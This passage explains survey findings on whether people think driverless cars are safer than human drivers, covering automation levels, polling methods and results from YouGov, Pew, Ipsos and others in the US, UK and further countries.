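# Whether the public thinks driverless cars are safer than human drivers: survey findings and what shapes the judgement

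## Driverless cars, driver assistance and how surveys measure opinion about them

A driverless car does all the driving on a trip, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Such cars have carried paying passengers in a few American and Chinese cities for some years. Over the same period, polling firms, universities and car-industry researchers have asked the public whether the cars drive more or less safely than people do. In most of these surveys, far more respondents favour human drivers than driverless cars. The size of the gap depends on which human driver the question specifies, whether respondents imagine riding in the car or crossing the road in front of it, and whether the question is about today or decades from now. It also depends on who answered and what they took "driverless" to mean.

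### What counts as driverless

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, which are the industry's standard terms. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public education campaign, puts the main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 up the system is driving, though at Level 3 the person must still take over when prompted. At Level 4 the person never has to take over, but the car works only under certain conditions. PAVE gives the example of a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere.

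Driver assistance, roughly SAE Levels 1 and 2, means features that steer, brake or accelerate while a human must keep watching the road. Driverless cars are Levels 4 and 5, and Level 3 belongs to neither group. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives a rule that is easier to remember: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

The best-known driverless cars today are the robotaxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, and Waymo's operate only in designated areas. The best-known driver assistance system is Tesla's. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a support page for owners, Tesla says the system changes lanes, makes turns and handles roundabouts on almost any road, but needs a driver's active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

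Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, published by the South Korean outlet iNews24, 설 (2026) reported that it gave more than 500,000 rides a week in September. Those rides have kept to city streets since November 11. California barred Waymo from its freeways that day after several cars drove into a construction zone, and the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Tesla has a smaller robotaxi fleet in Austin, and Baidu runs its Apollo Go service in several major Chinese cities. In 2027, Waymo plans to open in Tokyo and Baidu in London.

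### Why people mix the two up

Product names are an obvious reason people confuse driver assistance with driverless cars. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry also called the name misleading. Tesla now sells the same system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" but keeps the old name in the United States, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert found that little else had changed. The German sales page still ends by promoting Tesla's robotaxis, so shoppers see driver assistance and driverless cars advertised on the same page.

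Better names would probably not clear up all of the confusion. Some owners use Tesla's Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), although the law still treats them as the driver. Someone who watches while her car steers itself to work every morning could understandably think she owns a self-driving car. The distinction between driver assistance and driverless cars may soon get harder to see. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* that Tesla aims to let the first customers add their own Model Y cars to its robotaxi fleet in the second quarter of 2027.

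The number of people who are confused is hard to measure because any figure depends on which answers the tester counts as correct. The market research firm JD Power surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026 and found that 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024 (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026). Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticized an earlier JD Power quiz, arguing that its designers had misunderstood the SAE standard and asked "a nonsense question".

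Confusing driver assistance with driverless cars can change what a poll measures. An older survey by the insurance marketplace Policygenius found that 76% of Americans felt less safe in cars "with self-driving features", a phrase that covers driver assistance. Automotive Fleet's *Most Americans Wary of Sharing Road with Self-Driving Equipped Cars* presented the result as evidence about self-driving vehicles in general. In the same survey, 24% believed they could already buy a car designed to let them take their eyes off the road. A respondent thinking of Tesla's recalls was answering a different question from one thinking of a Waymo. Academic surveys have the same problem. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a study of 17 countries, lists as a limitation that some respondents may not have known the difference between driver assistance and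 full automation.

### Four questions that headlines run together

Even when everyone has the same car in mind, pollsters ask about it in at least four ways.

- A comparative judgement ranks driverless driving against human driving. The polling firm YouGov asks "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" and offers a driverless car or a car with an average person at the wheel. The human in the comparison is the benchmark driver, who may also be a professional or the respondent.
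- Comfort questions are about how a person would feel, for instance as a passenger or as a pedestrian nearby.
- Willingness questions are about what a person would do: take a ride, or buy the car.
- Support questions are about what the authorities should allow.

Suppose a retired teacher has read, and believes, that robotaxis crash less often than ordinary drivers. Asked which is safer, she picks the driverless car. She would still be tense in the back seat with nobody in front, so she answers "somewhat unsafe" when asked how she would feel riding in one. She would take one to the airport at five in the morning anyway, because she no longer likes driving in the dark, but she opposes licensing them in her town, where her nephew drives a cab. Her answers are consistent, but a pollster who asked only one of the four questions could record her as a supporter or an opponent, depending on the question.

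Answers in real polls also vary with the question. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) polled 1,112 US adult citizens in May. Only 7% called a driverless car safer to ride in than an average person's car, but 29% would feel safe as a passenger in one, 32% would want to ride in one (another 4% already had) and 31% supported driverless taxis where they live. At least a fifth of the sample would therefore feel safe in a car they did not consider safer than an average person's. That is sensible, just as it is sensible to drive while thinking, as most people do, that flying is safer.

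People's comfort with driverless cars depends on the situation. In *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala (2026) asked 8,567 US adults about four situations. About a quarter would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, and nearly as many would be comfortable driving alongside one, or walking or cycling near one. Only 16% would be comfortable sharing the ride with strangers, which Batur and Pendyala attribute more to the strangers than to the technology. JD Power instead combines seven measures, including comfort with riding, comfort with sharing the road and intention to buy, into a single index, which stood at 39 out of 100 in 2026. The index is useful for tracking a trend, but it can't show what share of people think driverless cars drive better than humans.

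### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. They recruit probability panels at random, usually from a list of postal addresses, so nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. They fill opt-in panels with volunteers, which is much cheaper, and adjust the results afterwards. YouGov's May poll used an opt-in panel.

Pollsters adjust their samples by weighting answers. If people over 65 make up a fifth of the sample but a quarter of the population, each of their answers counts 1.25 times. YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, region and several measures of voting and party. Its weights ranged from 0.051 to 6.507, so the heaviest answer counted more than a hundred times as much as the lightest.

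Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster chooses, and YouGov did not weight by miles driven or by enthusiasm for new technology. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be keener on gadgets than others of the same age and education, and if so, the weighting would not correct for it. JD Power's sample has a more visible gap. It includes only vehicle owners, so it misses people without a car, who have one of the most obvious uses for a robotaxi.

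Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat undecided people. When YouGov asked about driverless taxis, 31% supported them, 51% opposed them and 18% answered "not sure". Excluding the undecided raises support to 38%, so a reader comparing two polls needs to know whether each one's percentages include them. Batur and Pendyala's comfort scale has a middle answer, "neither", which probably attracts some people who would otherwise say they were not sure.

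### Margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure for the population through chance alone. Pollsters usually set it so that, if they repeated the poll many times, about 95 of every 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 0.98 divided by the square root of n.

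With 1,112 respondents, the margin of error would be 2.9 points if every response had equal weight. YouGov reports 3.9 because uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The usual correction multiplies the margin by the square root of 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is one. YouGov gives s as 0.89, so the multiplier is 1.34, and 2.9 times 1.34 is 3.9.

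The same calculation gives the margin for a subgroup, which is more than twice the full sample's if the subgroup is a fifth of its size. The poll included 217 people aged 65 and over. Dividing 0.98 by the square root of 217 gives 6.7 points, and the correction raises this to about 9, assuming the older group's weights are as uneven as everyone else's. If half of these respondents give some answer, the true share among older citizens could plausibly be as low as 41% or as high as 59%.

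These margins apply to answers near 50%, where sampling error is largest. For an answer that 7% of the whole sample chose, the margin is about 2 points.

For an opt-in panel, even the corrected margin of error is too small, because the formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random, when in fact they volunteered. The margin also doesn't account for question wording. YouGov found that 4% of its respondents had ridden in a driverless car, while Batur and Pendyala had found 7% a few months earlier. Sampling error in YouGov's figure explains only about 1.5 points either way. Differences between the questions may explain some of the rest. YouGov listed "I already have" among the answers to a question about wanting to ride, while Batur and Pendyala asked directly whether people had ridden in a driverless car, after first asking whether they had seen one.

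### Cross-tabulations and regression coefficients

Most published polls come with cross-tabulations, tables that split the answers by group. In YouGov's, 44% of people in the Northeast were very worried about driverless cars, against 22% in the West. The margin of error on a gap between two groups is larger than the margin on either group. Here it is about 12 points, so the 22-point gap is probably real. Waymo has run longest in western cities, which might explain the gap, but Westerners and Northeasterners may also differ in age, income or how much they drive, and a table split only by region doesn't adjust for those differences.

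Researchers usually use regression to separate the factors that may shape opinion. A regression coefficient is the estimated difference in an answer for a one-step difference in one factor, with the other measured factors held equal. Suppose people rate the safety of driverless cars from 1 to 5, and the coefficient for liking AI, also on a five-step scale, is 0.3. People who like AI one step more then rate the cars 0.3 points higher on average than others of the same age, income and so on. The size of the step matters when comparing coefficients. A coefficient of only 0.01 per year of age adds up to 0.4 points between people forty years apart. Each coefficient also has a margin of error, and if the resulting range includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

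Neither a table comparing groups nor a regression shows what causes people's opinions. Batur and Pendyala found that people who have ridden in driverless cars tend to be younger, richer and more educated, and that people with these traits are also more comfortable with the cars. If a table showed that riders were more comfortable than everyone else, the ride might have reassured them, or their age, income and education might explain both why they rode and why they were comfortable. A regression could hold those traits equal, but riders might still be more comfortable because nervous people never booked a ride. To find out whether the ride itself reassures people, researchers would have to offer rides to some people at random and compare them afterwards with people who got no offer.

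## How Americans answer when asked to compare driverless cars with human drivers

In May 2026 YouGov asked the same 1,112 Americans four versions of a question about whether a driverless car or a human driver was safer. The versions differed in who the human driver was, whether the respondent was riding or on foot, or the year.

| Which is safer? | Human driver | Driverless car | No difference | Not sure |
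|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in now, against "an average person" | 65% | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| To ride in now, against "you" | 72% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| To meet now as a pedestrian at a crosswalk, against "an average person" | 61% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| To ride in 50 years from now, against "an average person" | 34% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

Human drivers lead by at least 50 points on all three questions about the present, and in every age group, income band and region that YouGov reported. The 50-year question is close to a tie, because the 4-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about 6 points. Some rows add up to 99 or 101 because of rounding.

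The same people answered all four questions, so the differences between the rows can't come from one question reaching a more nervous sample. This makes the poll a reasonable test of wording, but an imperfect one, because each respondent saw several versions. Some may have repeated an earlier answer to be consistent, and others may have noticed what had changed and reacted to it. A cleaner test would show each version to a different random part of the sample.

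### Which human driver, and which road user

YouGov had asked the three present-day questions twice before, in March and September 2025. Each pair in the table is the share choosing the human driver, followed by the share choosing the driverless car.

| Which is safer now? | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ride in, against an average person | 68–6 | 70–7 | 65–7 |
| To ride in, against you | 74–8 | 76–6 | 72–8 |
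| To meet at a crosswalk, against an average person | 61–12 | 68–9 | 61–11 |

When the question compares a driverless car with the respondent instead of an average driver, the share choosing the human is 6 or 7 points higher every time. The share choosing the driverless car hardly changes, so almost all of the increase comes from people who had picked "no difference" or "not sure", some of whom apparently find it easier to choose when they are the driver. In May, those two answers together fell from 27% to 21%.

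The margin of error on a 7-point shift depends on how many people changed their answer in each direction. If b is the share who moved towards the human driver, c the share who moved away and n the number of respondents, the margin is 1.96 times the square root of (b + c − (b − c)²)/n, multiplied by 1.34 to account for YouGov's uneven weights. If 7% moved towards the human driver and nobody moved away, the margin is about 2 points. If 17% moved towards and 10% moved away, it is about 4 points. The shift is probably real in either case, and the fact that it appeared in three separate polls is better evidence than any single margin of error.

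The "you" question also changes the respondent's role from passenger to driver, in addition to changing the benchmark, so the extra points could reflect confidence in one's own driving or a liking for being in control.

Driverless cars probably do slightly better when respondents imagine meeting one on foot at a crosswalk, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In May, the share choosing the human driver fell 4 points in the crosswalk version, the share choosing the driverless car rose 4, and the two neutral answers did not change. In March 2025, the human driver's share fell 7 points and the driverless car's rose 6. In September, the shift was only 2 points each way, which could easily be chance.

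### Rating each car separately

Besides asking people to rank the cars, YouGov asked how safe they would feel in several roles, with and without driverless cars. The answers may help explain the crosswalk result. In May, 81% said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, compared with 29% in a driverless car. Only 2% said they would feel very unsafe with a human driver, compared with 32% in a driverless car.

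When asked about driving in a city, 69% of respondents said they would feel safe if the city had no driverless cars, and 31% if it had them. When asked about walking, 65% and 27% said the same. The share who would feel safe with driverless cars is therefore similar in every role, between 27% and 31%, while feelings about human drivers vary a lot. People are much less comfortable with human drivers when they are on foot than when they are passengers. Driverless cars may compare better in the crosswalk question simply because people already regard human drivers as a danger to pedestrians.

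The ratings are not perfectly comparable, however. The phrase "a car driven by a person" doesn't specify an average person, and many respondents probably pictured a spouse or friend. A city with driverless cars still has plenty of human drivers, so a pedestrian who feels unsafe there may be worried about both.

Many polls don't ask people to rate human drivers, which makes it harder to compare them with driverless cars. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, while 16% would be somewhat comfortable and 7% extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Pew recruits its panel at random, so its sample is better than YouGov's. But this measures comfort and doesn't compare driverless cars with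 human drivers, and some of the 71% might be uneasy in any taxi. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that people were less comfortable with AI driving their taxis than with AI proofreading.

Questions about preference measure views on safety even less directly. In another YouGov poll, 78% of 1,002 adults said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same. Fear of a crash is only one possible reason. When YouGov asked in May about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose job losses for human drivers and 49% chose the lack of human assistance.

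### Fifty years from now

Moving the date to 2076 had by far the largest effect of any change YouGov made to its ranking question. Support for the average person fell from 65% to 34%, while support for the driverless car rose from 7% to 30%. "Not sure" responses rose by 11 points.

Respondents were more optimistic when YouGov didn't ask them to compare driverless cars with human-driven ones. In the same poll, 51% expected driverless cars to be safer in 50 years than they are now, and 13% expected them to be less safe. But only 30% expected them to be safer than an average person's car in 50 years. So at least 21% of the sample expected driverless cars to improve but didn't predict that they would be safer than an average person's car. These respondents may think driverless cars have a very long way to go, or they may expect human-driven cars to improve too, since an average person's car in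 2076 will presumably have much better driver assistance than today's.

YouGov published no 50-year question in its 2025 polls, so this result comes from a single survey. The shift is far too big to be sampling error, but the exact balance between 34% and 30% shouldn't be given much weight.

### From one ride to the whole road system

Besides asking which car is safer to ride in, YouGov asked what would happen to the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents if driverless cars became widespread. In May 2026, 34% expected an increase, 21% a decrease and 16% no difference, while 29% were not sure. When YouGov asked about the effect of driverless cars on "road safety", 28% said positive, 32% negative and 25% neither, while 14% were not sure.

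The public is still more negative than positive on both items, by 13 points and 4 points. Those gaps are much smaller than the 58-point lead the average person had over a driverless car when respondents compared single rides. The September 2025 poll was the most negative of the three, with 42% expecting more deaths and injuries and 16% expecting fewer. Even then, the 26-point gap was less than half the 63-point gap in the single-ride comparison.

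At least 31% of the May sample called the average person's car safer to ride in but did not predict more casualties from a general switch to driverless cars. At least 14% expected fewer casualties but did not call a driverless car safer today. These answers can be consistent because the questions cover different times. YouGov asked which car is "currently" safer to ride in, but asked about casualties at a time when driverless cars are widespread. People disagree about when that will be. A quarter expected it by 2049 and 22% in the second half of the century, while 12% said never and 26% were not sure. A person who thinks the cars will spread only once they work well can reasonably prefer a human driver now and expect fewer casualties later.

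Other explanations are possible. A question about national casualties might make people think of drunk and exhausted drivers, while a question about a ride probably makes them think of someone reasonably competent. The casualty question also doesn't mention a human driver, and its answer options are different. Because YouGov changed all of these together, the comparison can't show how much difference it makes to ask about the whole road system instead of one trip, even though both questions were in the same survey.

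Responses to the two system-wide items also differed, with twice as many people unsure about casualties as about road safety. People may be more willing to give a general verdict than to predict a number, and "neither positive nor negative" is an easy answer for someone with no firm view, but two items are too few to support this explanation with confidence.

### AI against people who drive for a living

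Pew's best-known comparison uses a different benchmark, professional drivers. In August 2024 it asked 5,410 US adults, again from its probability panel, to compare today's AI with "people whose job it is to" do each of eight tasks, including driving someone from one place to another. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers with those of 1,013 AI experts.

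| Task | Public: AI better | AI worse | Same | Not sure | Experts: AI better | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% | 33% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 31% |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 19% | 37% | 20% | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| Decide who gets a loan | 19% | 39% | 20% | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Write a news story | 19% | 41% | 20% | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Provide customer service | 19% | 47% | 19% | 16% | 42% | 38% |
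| Write a song | 14% | 43% | 19% | 23% | 16% | 62% |
| Decide who gets parole | 10% | 49% | 11% | 29% | 20% | 48% |
| Make a hiring decision | 11% | 51% | 15% | 22% | 19% | 55% |

The public did not rate AI ahead of humans on any of the eight tasks. For driving, the gap between the shares answering "worse" and "better" was 18 points, and only medical diagnosis had a smaller gap. Americans were considerably more negative about AI making hiring decisions, so it is hard to argue from these figures that they especially distrust AI as a driver.

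The experts rated AI higher at driving than at any other task. Just over half said it would do better than professional drivers, 26% said worse, 17% said about the same, and only 5% were not sure. The share answering "better" was 32 points higher among the experts than among the public. This was the largest gap for any task, followed by customer service at 23 points. The experts did not favour AI at everything, and were about as unimpressed as the public by its songs.

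Experts were also much more likely to give an opinion, but this explains very little of the difference. Excluding undecided respondents, 25% of the public and 54% of the experts said that AI would drive better, still a gap of 29 points.

Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, then emailed those who lived in the United States an invitation to an online survey. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Respondents had to confirm that their work or research related to AI.

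This was a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it was not a random sample of AI experts. No complete list of AI experts exists, so people who never present at conferences had no chance of selection. There are also no reliable population figures for weighting the answers, so McClain and colleagues left them unweighted and said that they represented only the experts who responded. Pew's published margin of error for the group, 3.1 points, is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,013 people. It doesn't account for who was on Pew's list or who replied.

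The makeup of the expert group could have affected its answers a good deal. About three-quarters were men, 40% were students and two-thirds worked at a college or university. On a broader question, 63% of the men and 36% of the women thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, for an overall figure of 56%. If women had made up half the group and answered the same way, that figure would have been about 50%. Correcting the driving result by a similar amount would still leave the experts' view far from the public's.

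Their expertise may not cover road safety. An author at an AI conference might work on translation or the ethics of hiring software, and might never have read a crash report. The 51% is good evidence that people close to AI thought more highly of its driving in 2024 than the public did, but weaker evidence of how safe the cars were.

### A decade from now

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll of 1,122 adult citizens that compared AI with professional drivers. Asked about driving cars now, 16% said AI was much or somewhat better, 15% said it was about equal, 54% said it was worse and 14% were not sure. Asked about a decade from now, 23% said AI would be better, 23% equal and 42% worse, while 14% were not sure.

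When respondents were asked about ten years from now rather than today, the share answering "better" rose by 7 points and the share answering "equal" rose by 8. The rise in "better" was modest compared with most of the ten tasks YouGov asked about in both forms. The share expecting AI to outdo professionals rose by 15 points for translation and for software, and by 12 for medical diagnosis. Only therapy and writing TV scripts gained less than driving. About as many respondents expected AI to outdo professional drivers within a decade (23%) as expected it to outdo surgeons (25%), which is rather surprising, given that driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several cities.

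The result was similar in March 2024, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked 1,145 people the same question about the decade ahead. In that survey, 22% said AI would drive better than professionals and 43% said worse. Compared with the result above, the "equal" share was 5 points lower and the "not sure" share was 3 points higher.

In both polls, people rate future machine drivers more highly than present ones. But the 50-year question compares machines with an average person on safety, while the decade question compares them with professionals on capability. The answers for now, a decade ahead and 50 years ahead therefore can't be combined into one trend to show when the public expects machines to match human drivers.

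### Differences that appear only between surveys

YouGov varied some of the wording within single polls, asking about an average person and oneself, riding and walking, and the present and the future. None of these polls varied whether the question mentioned an average or a professional driver, said "safer" or "better", or said "driverless car" or "AI". The only evidence on those differences comes from comparing separate surveys, which usually differ in several ways at once.

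In two YouGov polls, a larger share of Americans favored the machine over professional drivers than over an average person, which is puzzling because professionals should be harder to beat. In August 2025, 16% said that AI was already better than professional drivers. In September, only 7% said that a driverless car was safer to ride in than an average person's car. The polls used the same opt-in panel and were less than six weeks apart, so neither the type of panel nor a real change in opinion is likely to explain the difference.

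The answers may differ because the questions measure different things. A respondent could think AI is good at finding the right street and braking smoothly but still think a human is less likely to crash. The phrase "safer to ride in" also encourages people to imagine themselves as passengers. The answer scale may matter too, because the August poll offered the cautious option "somewhat better", which accounted for 11 of the 16 points. Some people may also have a low opinion of taxi drivers, but this is a less likely explanation.

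Pew and YouGov got different results even when both used professional drivers as the benchmark. In Pew's 2024 poll, 19% said driverless cars would do better and 37% said worse. A year later, YouGov found 16% and 54%. YouGov had fewer undecided respondents, but excluding them from both polls still leaves 49% saying worse in Pew's and about 63% in YouGov's. Both polls also asked about diagnosis, news writing and customer service. Ranked by the share saying "better" minus the share saying "worse", driving came second to diagnosis in Pew's poll and last in YouGov's, just behind customer service. The polls differed in sample, year, answer scale and task description, and there is no good way to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap in results.

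Headlines can also make results look different by combining answers. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked registered voters in 2017 to compare self-driving cars with the average human driver, 22% said they were safer, 35% less safe and 18% about the same. Graham (2017) added the 22% and the 18% for the headline *Forty Percent Of Voters Think Autonomous Cars Are as Safe or Safer*. The sum is correct, but a headline reporting that only 22% thought the cars were safer would have been equally accurate. The same addition gives 19% for YouGov's May 2026 question. For Pew's 2024 item it gives 39%, slightly more than the 37% who said AI would drive worse, so the Pew poll could have supported a fairly positive headline despite its discouraging figure of 19%.

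Offering "not sure" as an answer, as YouGov and Pew both did, has a similar effect. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 12% chose it when the comparison was with their own driving, and 29% when the question was about future casualties. Excluding unsure respondents raises the average person's share in the May ride question from 65% to about 77%, and changes the 50-year result to 46% to 41%. These adjusted figures assume that the undecided would split like everyone else. Without the option, some might have guessed, chosen "no difference" or skipped the question. Finding out would take a poll that hid "not sure" from a random half of its respondents.

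## How people in other countries answer

British people seem at least as wary of driverless cars as Americans. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about the cars, the highest share among the eight countries. The other seven were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a report in the British magazine Auto Express. Most of the countries leaned towards discomfort, while Singapore was the outlier, with 43% positive.

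Accounts of the British figure differ on what made people uncomfortable. The text on AutoSpies says 73% were uncomfortable with Britain allowing driverless cars on its roads. The original Auto Express report, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), says Britons were the most uncomfortable about riding in one, and that they feared job losses most. Neither version compares the safety of driverless cars with that of human drivers.

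In 2025, YouGov asked Britons and Americans the same question, which allows a more direct comparison. Given two taxis with the same price and convenience, 85% of the 1,000 Britons polled would choose the one with a human driver and 6% the driverless one, compared with 78% and 9% of Americans. The margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 3.5 points, so Britons are probably a little more reluctant. In the same polls, 59% of Britons and 53% of Americans said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances.

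British discomfort with self-driving cars may not have changed much in five years. In April 2021 YouGov also found that 73% would be uncomfortable as a passenger in one, although that poll had a margin of error of 5.3 points and may have used different wording.

### Taxis, permission and London

In March 2026, the polling firm Opinium asked 2,050 UK adults about taxis for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports that 71% would prefer a human driver and 8% a driverless car. YouGov's figure for a human driver was higher, at 85%, but almost all of the difference is in the share who chose neither, which was 21% in Opinium's poll and 9% in YouGov's. Among people who chose, 90% picked the human driver in Opinium's poll and 93% in YouGov's.

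People who prefer a human driver may still accept a driverless car. In Opinium's poll, 29% said they would probably ride home in one after a night out, so at least 21% of the sample would probably do so without preferring a driverless taxi in general. A third saw no benefits in driverless cars, while 31% named fewer drunk or dangerous drivers as a benefit.

In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether cars with no human driver on board should be allowed on British roads. About a fifth said they should and 62% said they should not. Of the same people, 23% said they would ride in one if the law allowed it and 68% said they would not.

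Londoners were less opposed when YouGov polled 1,053 of them in June for the city's elected assembly. The London Assembly's *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles* (2026) reports that 42% opposed having the vehicles in London and 29% supported it. The question was worded differently from January's, so the gap between London and the country could be smaller than it looks. In the same June poll, 48% worried about how the vehicles would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations. Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis, granted robotaxi licences in August.

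YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Americans also judged driverless cars much more favourably when YouGov asked about the distant future. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*, most Londoners said they would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, so they are not uneasy about automation in general. The difference might be because trains have an easier task, running on tracks that pedestrians and cyclists mostly stay off, or because Londoners are used to driverless trains, which have run on the Docklands Light Railway since the 1980s.

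### Surveys that name a human driver

Few surveys outside the United States ask people to compare driverless cars with human drivers. YouGov's 2021 British poll of 1,200 people asked which would make better decisions in a high-risk situation, such as a potential accident. It found that 72% trusted the human driver and 12% the self-driving car. The gap is about as wide as the American one, but people may trust a machine least in an emergency.

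UK drivers also answer much like Americans when they compare the car with themselves. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 drivers by the research company Consumer Intelligence, in which 73% said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 72% of Americans said they would be safer driving themselves.

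The German insurer Allianz (2025) got far more favourable answers when it surveyed more than 8,000 people in Austria, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It found that 56% expected autonomous cars to be at least as safe as human-driven ones. The figure was 65% in Italy, 57% in Germany and 44% in the UK.

When YouGov asked Americans about riding in a car now, the equivalent answers added up to only 19%. That is about a third of the European figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Allianz asked what people expected, which leads people to think about the future. When YouGov asked Americans about 50 years from now, "driverless car" and "no difference" together came to 40%, not far below the UK's 44%. Allianz also reported "safer" and "as safe" as one figure, so its results don't show how many Europeans thought the cars would be safer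 than human drivers.

Many of the people who gave Allianz this favourable answer also had serious doubts. Across the seven countries, 72% thought the technology too new and untested, and 64% would be comfortable only if they could take back control at any time, which a robotaxi passenger can't do. Vienna.at's *Great Distrust Towards Autonomous Vehicles in Austria* reports that 54% of Austrian respondents rated autonomous cars at least as safe as human-driven ones and 84% wanted to be able to take over, so at least 38% must have said both.

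Allianz's country figures for specific worries are less reliable. Its *Brits most concerned in Europe about self-driving vehicles* (2025) averages the percentages for six worries and puts the UK highest at 71%, with France at 67% and Germany at 64%. But its table gives Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy and Switzerland identical percentages on all six, which is almost certainly an error or a pooled result. The table also puts the share of Austrians worried about unforeseen situations at 67%, while Vienna.at reports 72%.

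### Feeling safe in 31 countries

In the widest recent survey, the polling firm Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,722 people in 31 countries in November and December 2025. It asked whether they agreed that they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car. The question measures comfort, because it does not ask for a comparison with human drivers. On average, 36% agreed and 36% disagreed, but answers varied widely between countries. The table shows the share who would feel safe minus the share who would not in 14 of the countries.

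| Country | Safe minus not safe (points) | Who the sample represents |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | +58 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| India | +47 | Part of the urban population |
| China | +39 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| Indonesia | +38 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| Singapore | +19 | More urban, educated or affluent people |
| South Korea | +9 | General population under 75 |
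| Japan | −4 | General population under 75 |
| Spain | −5 | General population under 75 |
| Poland | −7 | General population under 75 |
| Italy | −10 | General population under 75 |
| Germany | −21 | General population under 75 |
| United States | −25 | General population under 75 |
| Great Britain | −28 | General population under 75 |
| France | −37 | General population under 75 |

All eight countries in YouGov's study are also in the Ipsos survey. Singapore was well ahead of the other seven in both, but a different country came last in each. Ipsos found the French more negative than the British, and no clear difference between the British and the Americans. With about 1,000 respondents in each country, the margin of error on the gap between two of these scores is 7 or 8 points, so even the 9-point gap between France and Britain is only just outside it.

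Britain comes last or close to it in several other surveys. The law firm Kennedys polled more than 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, China, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States, and the British were the least supportive of driverless cars (Smyth, 2019, *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*). The UK also had the lowest share in Allianz's safety comparison. The British seem to be among the most sceptical people in Europe, but whether they are the most sceptical depends on the poll.

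Germans' answers depend heavily on the type of question. More than half told Allianz they expected autonomous cars to be at least as safe as human-driven ones, but Ipsos found Germans clearly more likely to feel unsafe than safe in an autonomous car.

Smaller surveys mostly have results similar in direction to Ipsos's. A Polish study found that 35% of respondents viewed autonomous vehicles in general positively, 34% viewed them negatively and 31% were undecided, Poland Insight reported. The Chinese carmaker XPeng found that 70% of people in China would get in a self-driving car, against 13% in six European countries, according to Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*. XPeng has a commercial interest in the subject, and a gap that large deserves some caution, but an earlier six-country survey by the consultancy Deloitte also found that Chinese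 people trusted autonomous vehicles most, by a large margin, as the World Economic Forum (2020) noted.

### Two older surveys with wider coverage

Two earlier projects covered many more countries than Ipsos, and they point in opposite directions.

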